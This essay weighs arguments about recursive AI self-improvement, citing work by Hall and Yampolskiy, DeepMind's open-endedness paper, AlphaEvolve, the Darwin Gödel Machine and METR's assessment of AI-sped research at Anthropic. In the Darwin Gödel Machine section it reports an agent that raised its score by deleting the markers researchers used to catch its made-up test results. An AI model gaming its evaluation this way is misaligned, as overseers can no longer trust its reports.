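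It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, so he gives a second version that replaces intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming. Better programmers could build systems that program better still. He leaves open whether other abilities would improve along with programming.

### Doubts about improvement without limit

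Long before language models, many researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that keeps improving itself as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, sets out their reasons. One was that Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and rules of thumb, did well at first and then stalled. Another was that every known intelligence seems to have a limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. A third was that fast learning requires strong assumptions, which limit what a system can learn.

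Hall himself rejects the bootstrap fallacy. He mainly argues that science as a whole has no obvious ceiling, even though each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may cling to a wrong assumption. A community of scientists tries many assumptions and eventually finds ones that fit. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a scientist, they can also build a community of such machines.

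This is a good reply to the third reason, because the members of a community don't all need the same assumptions. It also led Hall to expect slow progress, since many AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists before they could improve themselves without limit. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming has been one of the first skilled jobs that AI does well, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

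Hall also uses biological reproduction, but only as an analogy. No factory can build a complete copy of itself, yet cells can, so engineers' repeated failure to build something doesn't prove it is impossible.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a longer list of obstacles and distinguishes ordinary self-improvement from *recursive* self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. Its example of the ordinary kind is a program that makes other programs run faster. If you apply the program to itself, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second. After a few more rounds it stops improving, because it only gets quicker at finding the same improvements and doesn't find better ones.

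Yampolskiy also attempts to prove that deliberate recursive self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, and then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But a program that cannot solve a problem now may become able to solve it later, and the same reasoning would imply that no child could ever learn algebra.

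He cites a more careful result by Mahoney about a program that repeatedly rewrites itself. As with the rows of Rule 110, the first version and the number n are enough to produce the nth version. The Kolmogorov complexity of the versions therefore grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits more than the first. This limits how much information such a program can gain, but not how well it can perform. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and by this measure gained hardly any information from its training, yet it became far better than any human player. A system that runs experiments can also take in new information at every step.

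Another obstacle is that a system would have to test intelligence above its own level. In some areas this is easy. People who cannot beat a Go program can still see which of two programs wins, and a simple proof checker can verify a proof it could never have found. Judgement about politics, for example, is much harder to test if the successor is supposed to be wiser than the tester.

Improving a system doesn't require understanding it completely. Evolution improved brains without any understanding, and developers have made language models far more capable without being able to explain most of what the weights do. A system might therefore design a better successor even if it is too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain.

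Yampolskiy's worry about hidden errors is more serious. Faults that do no harm at first can accumulate from version to version until the system breaks or misjudges whether its successors are better. Keeping old versions helps if the system breaks, but it doesn't help with misjudgment unless somebody notices that the test used to judge successors has gone wrong.

Physics limits how much any computer can calculate, and a game like checkers, which a computer has solved, leaves no room for better play. But nothing suggests that these limits lie at the human level. A machine could surpass every person and then stop improving, so even a correct argument against *unlimited* self-improvement would not rule out exceeding human intelligence.

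### Whether superhuman intelligence must be open-ended

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argue that artificial superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing items, such as designs, proofs or strategies, that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the Tth item after seeing the first t.

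- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However many products the observer has seen, some future one will be even harder to predict.
- *Learnability*: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the earlier products makes each later one easier to predict.

An engineer who has studied the first ten aircraft from an inventive design program might have an expected error of 3 when predicting the 20th aircraft and 5 when predicting the 30th. If her error for the 30th falls to 2 after she has studied the first 29, she is learning from the designs. A television showing random static doesn't stay novel, because once she knows it is random, later images are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated random patterns, it stays novel but she can't learn from it.

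The result depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft, and an alien who knew all about flight would find nothing new in them.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended in its narrow domain, treating the successive versions of its strategy during training as its products. These versions found winning moves that professionals would rarely have played. People who studied the versions got better at playing against AlphaGo, but later versions could still beat them. However, the version that played Lee Sedol had fixed weights, so it was superhuman at Go without being open-ended, although the training process that produced it was open-ended.

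Hughes and colleagues do not count a language model trained on a fixed collection of text as open-ended. An observer who had learned everything in that text could eventually predict the model's output as well as anyone can, so its output would stop being novel. Such a model can seem open-ended to people for a long time because nobody can remember so much text. Hughes and colleagues mention two ways around this limit. Developers can keep retraining the model on new data, or the model can combine ideas in its context while something outside it checks the results. In the second case, a model with fixed weights might be part of an open-ended system if a proof checker tests its ideas and a file stores the successful ones for later use.

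Their case for necessity starts from a definition of artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human. People and societies keep discovering things, so a system that outdoes them must too. This is close to true by definition if discovery is among the tasks. It is less clear that discovery must be *endless*. An individual scientist makes discoveries for only a few decades, so a machine that made better ones for a century and then stopped would exceed every individual, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

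Hughes and colleagues allow that a system can be open-ended for a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned tasks in simulated 3D worlds but did little that was new after about a month of training.

The requirement that people can learn from the system follows even less. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system would stop being open-ended to human observers if its products became too complex for people to understand, which they see as a danger that designers should prevent. But a machine doesn't become less intelligent when people fail to keep up with it. For instance, no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped find in November 2026, although Lean has checked it, and this is hardly evidence that Claude is less intelligent.

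Hughes and colleagues also make a more practical claim, that nobody is likely to collect in advance a fixed dataset that could teach a system to keep making discoveries indefinitely. Inventors rarely record how their ideas developed, and the system has to respond to what it has already produced. The paper admits that such a dataset must exist in principle, since any future superintelligence will have learned from some finite amount of data. This claim is therefore about feasibility and speed rather than impossibility, and it is more convincing than their other one.

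Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness does not involve reproduction. They compare it with Soros and Stanley's earlier (2014) conditions for open-ended evolution, which require individuals to meet some minimum standard before they can reproduce. Hughes and colleagues keep the idea of continuing novelty but do not require the system to be evolutionary.

### Variation and selection without a self-replicator

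Engineers can still use ideas from evolution. POET, one of Hughes and colleagues' examples, trained a population of simulated agents, each paired with its own terrain. The program created new terrains by making small random changes to existing ones, and it sometimes moved an agent from one terrain to another. Agents mastered terrains that they could not learn through direct training, because skills from one terrain helped on another. The program managed the whole population, so the agents did not copy themselves.

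Random changes are a slow way to improve a computer program, because most of them break it. A language model can suggest changes that make sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, works like this:

1. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an automatic test that scores the results.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to Gemini, DeepMind's language model.
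3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. The test scores the new program, and the system stores promising ones in a database for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up part of the software that Google uses to train Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by about 1%. Gemini thus helped make its successors slightly cheaper to train.

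The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in 2025, is closer to self-improvement because its agents edit their own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the newer system tests its changes instead.

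The system started with one simple coding agent. In each round, it chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent looked at records of tasks it had failed, suggested an improvement and wrote a new version of its own code with that change. The new agent then attempted a set of programming tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

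The researchers also ran two comparisons. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never designed others. In the other, each round continued from the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive. Both scored lower than the full system, so better designers helped, as did the ability to return to an older version after a dead end. But the system with the fixed designer still improved, which counts against the view that agents must produce their own offspring.

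People supplied the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents. The model's weights never changed, so only the software around it evolved. Selection can also go wrong. One agent was supposed to stop making up the results of tests it had not run, but it raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

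A much larger example is the development of new language models, where older models now do part of the work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined how much difference this makes at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, with access to staff interviews and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

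METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, more staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

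Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae also notes METR's warnings that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Both could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

Staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, putting their productivity with the latest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and even if they were accurate, they would measure individual productivity rather than the company's overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* explains the difference with an earlier, lower estimate, in which engineers worked 1.6 times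 as fast but overall AI progress sped up by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of research, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment that did not rely on self-reports. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment used a single task and did not include a group working without AI.

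People still direct the work at Anthropic. METR heard that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR's view, saying that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models. When people and AI improve AI together, Yampolskiy calls it *indirect* recursive improvement.

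METR's assessment is good evidence that models can help produce better successors without replicating themselves. It also gives a reason not to treat such help as necessary, since Anthropic's models were already improving at about half the present rate before October 2025, when AI contributed much less to the research.

### Which parts of evolution improvement needs

Natural selection requires variation, selection and inheritance. Each has a counterpart in these projects, and none of the counterparts is a self-replicating organism.

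| Process | Where new versions come from | What decides which are better | What carries the gains forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Mutation and the mixing of genes | Survival and reproduction | Genes |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini's changes to code | A test written by people | A database of programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' changes to their own code | Programming tasks chosen by people | An archive of agents |
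| Development of Claude | Ideas from researchers and models | Test results and researchers' judgement | Code, data and written findings |

Variation seems necessary in the weak sense that a better version has to differ from the last one. The variation doesn't have to be random, and a designer who can predict which changes will work needs far fewer attempts. A population isn't strictly necessary, since ordinary training improves a single model, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive shows that keeping several versions can help.

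Inheritance is necessary for gains to build on one another. For example, the language model that edited its own weights lost each improvement when the next session began. But a saved file is enough to preserve a gain, whether a person, a program or the model itself saves it.

Selection is the hardest part of self-replication to replace with design. When an organism leaves no offspring, its line ends without anyone judging it, but engineers need a way to tell whether a new machine is better. They could avoid trial and error by proving in advance that a change would help, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would, but nobody can prove this for most changes. Testing works well when the goal is a faster program or a mathematical proof. For a skill such as political judgement, a poor test could favour machines that merely look better, and copying those machines would spread the mistake.
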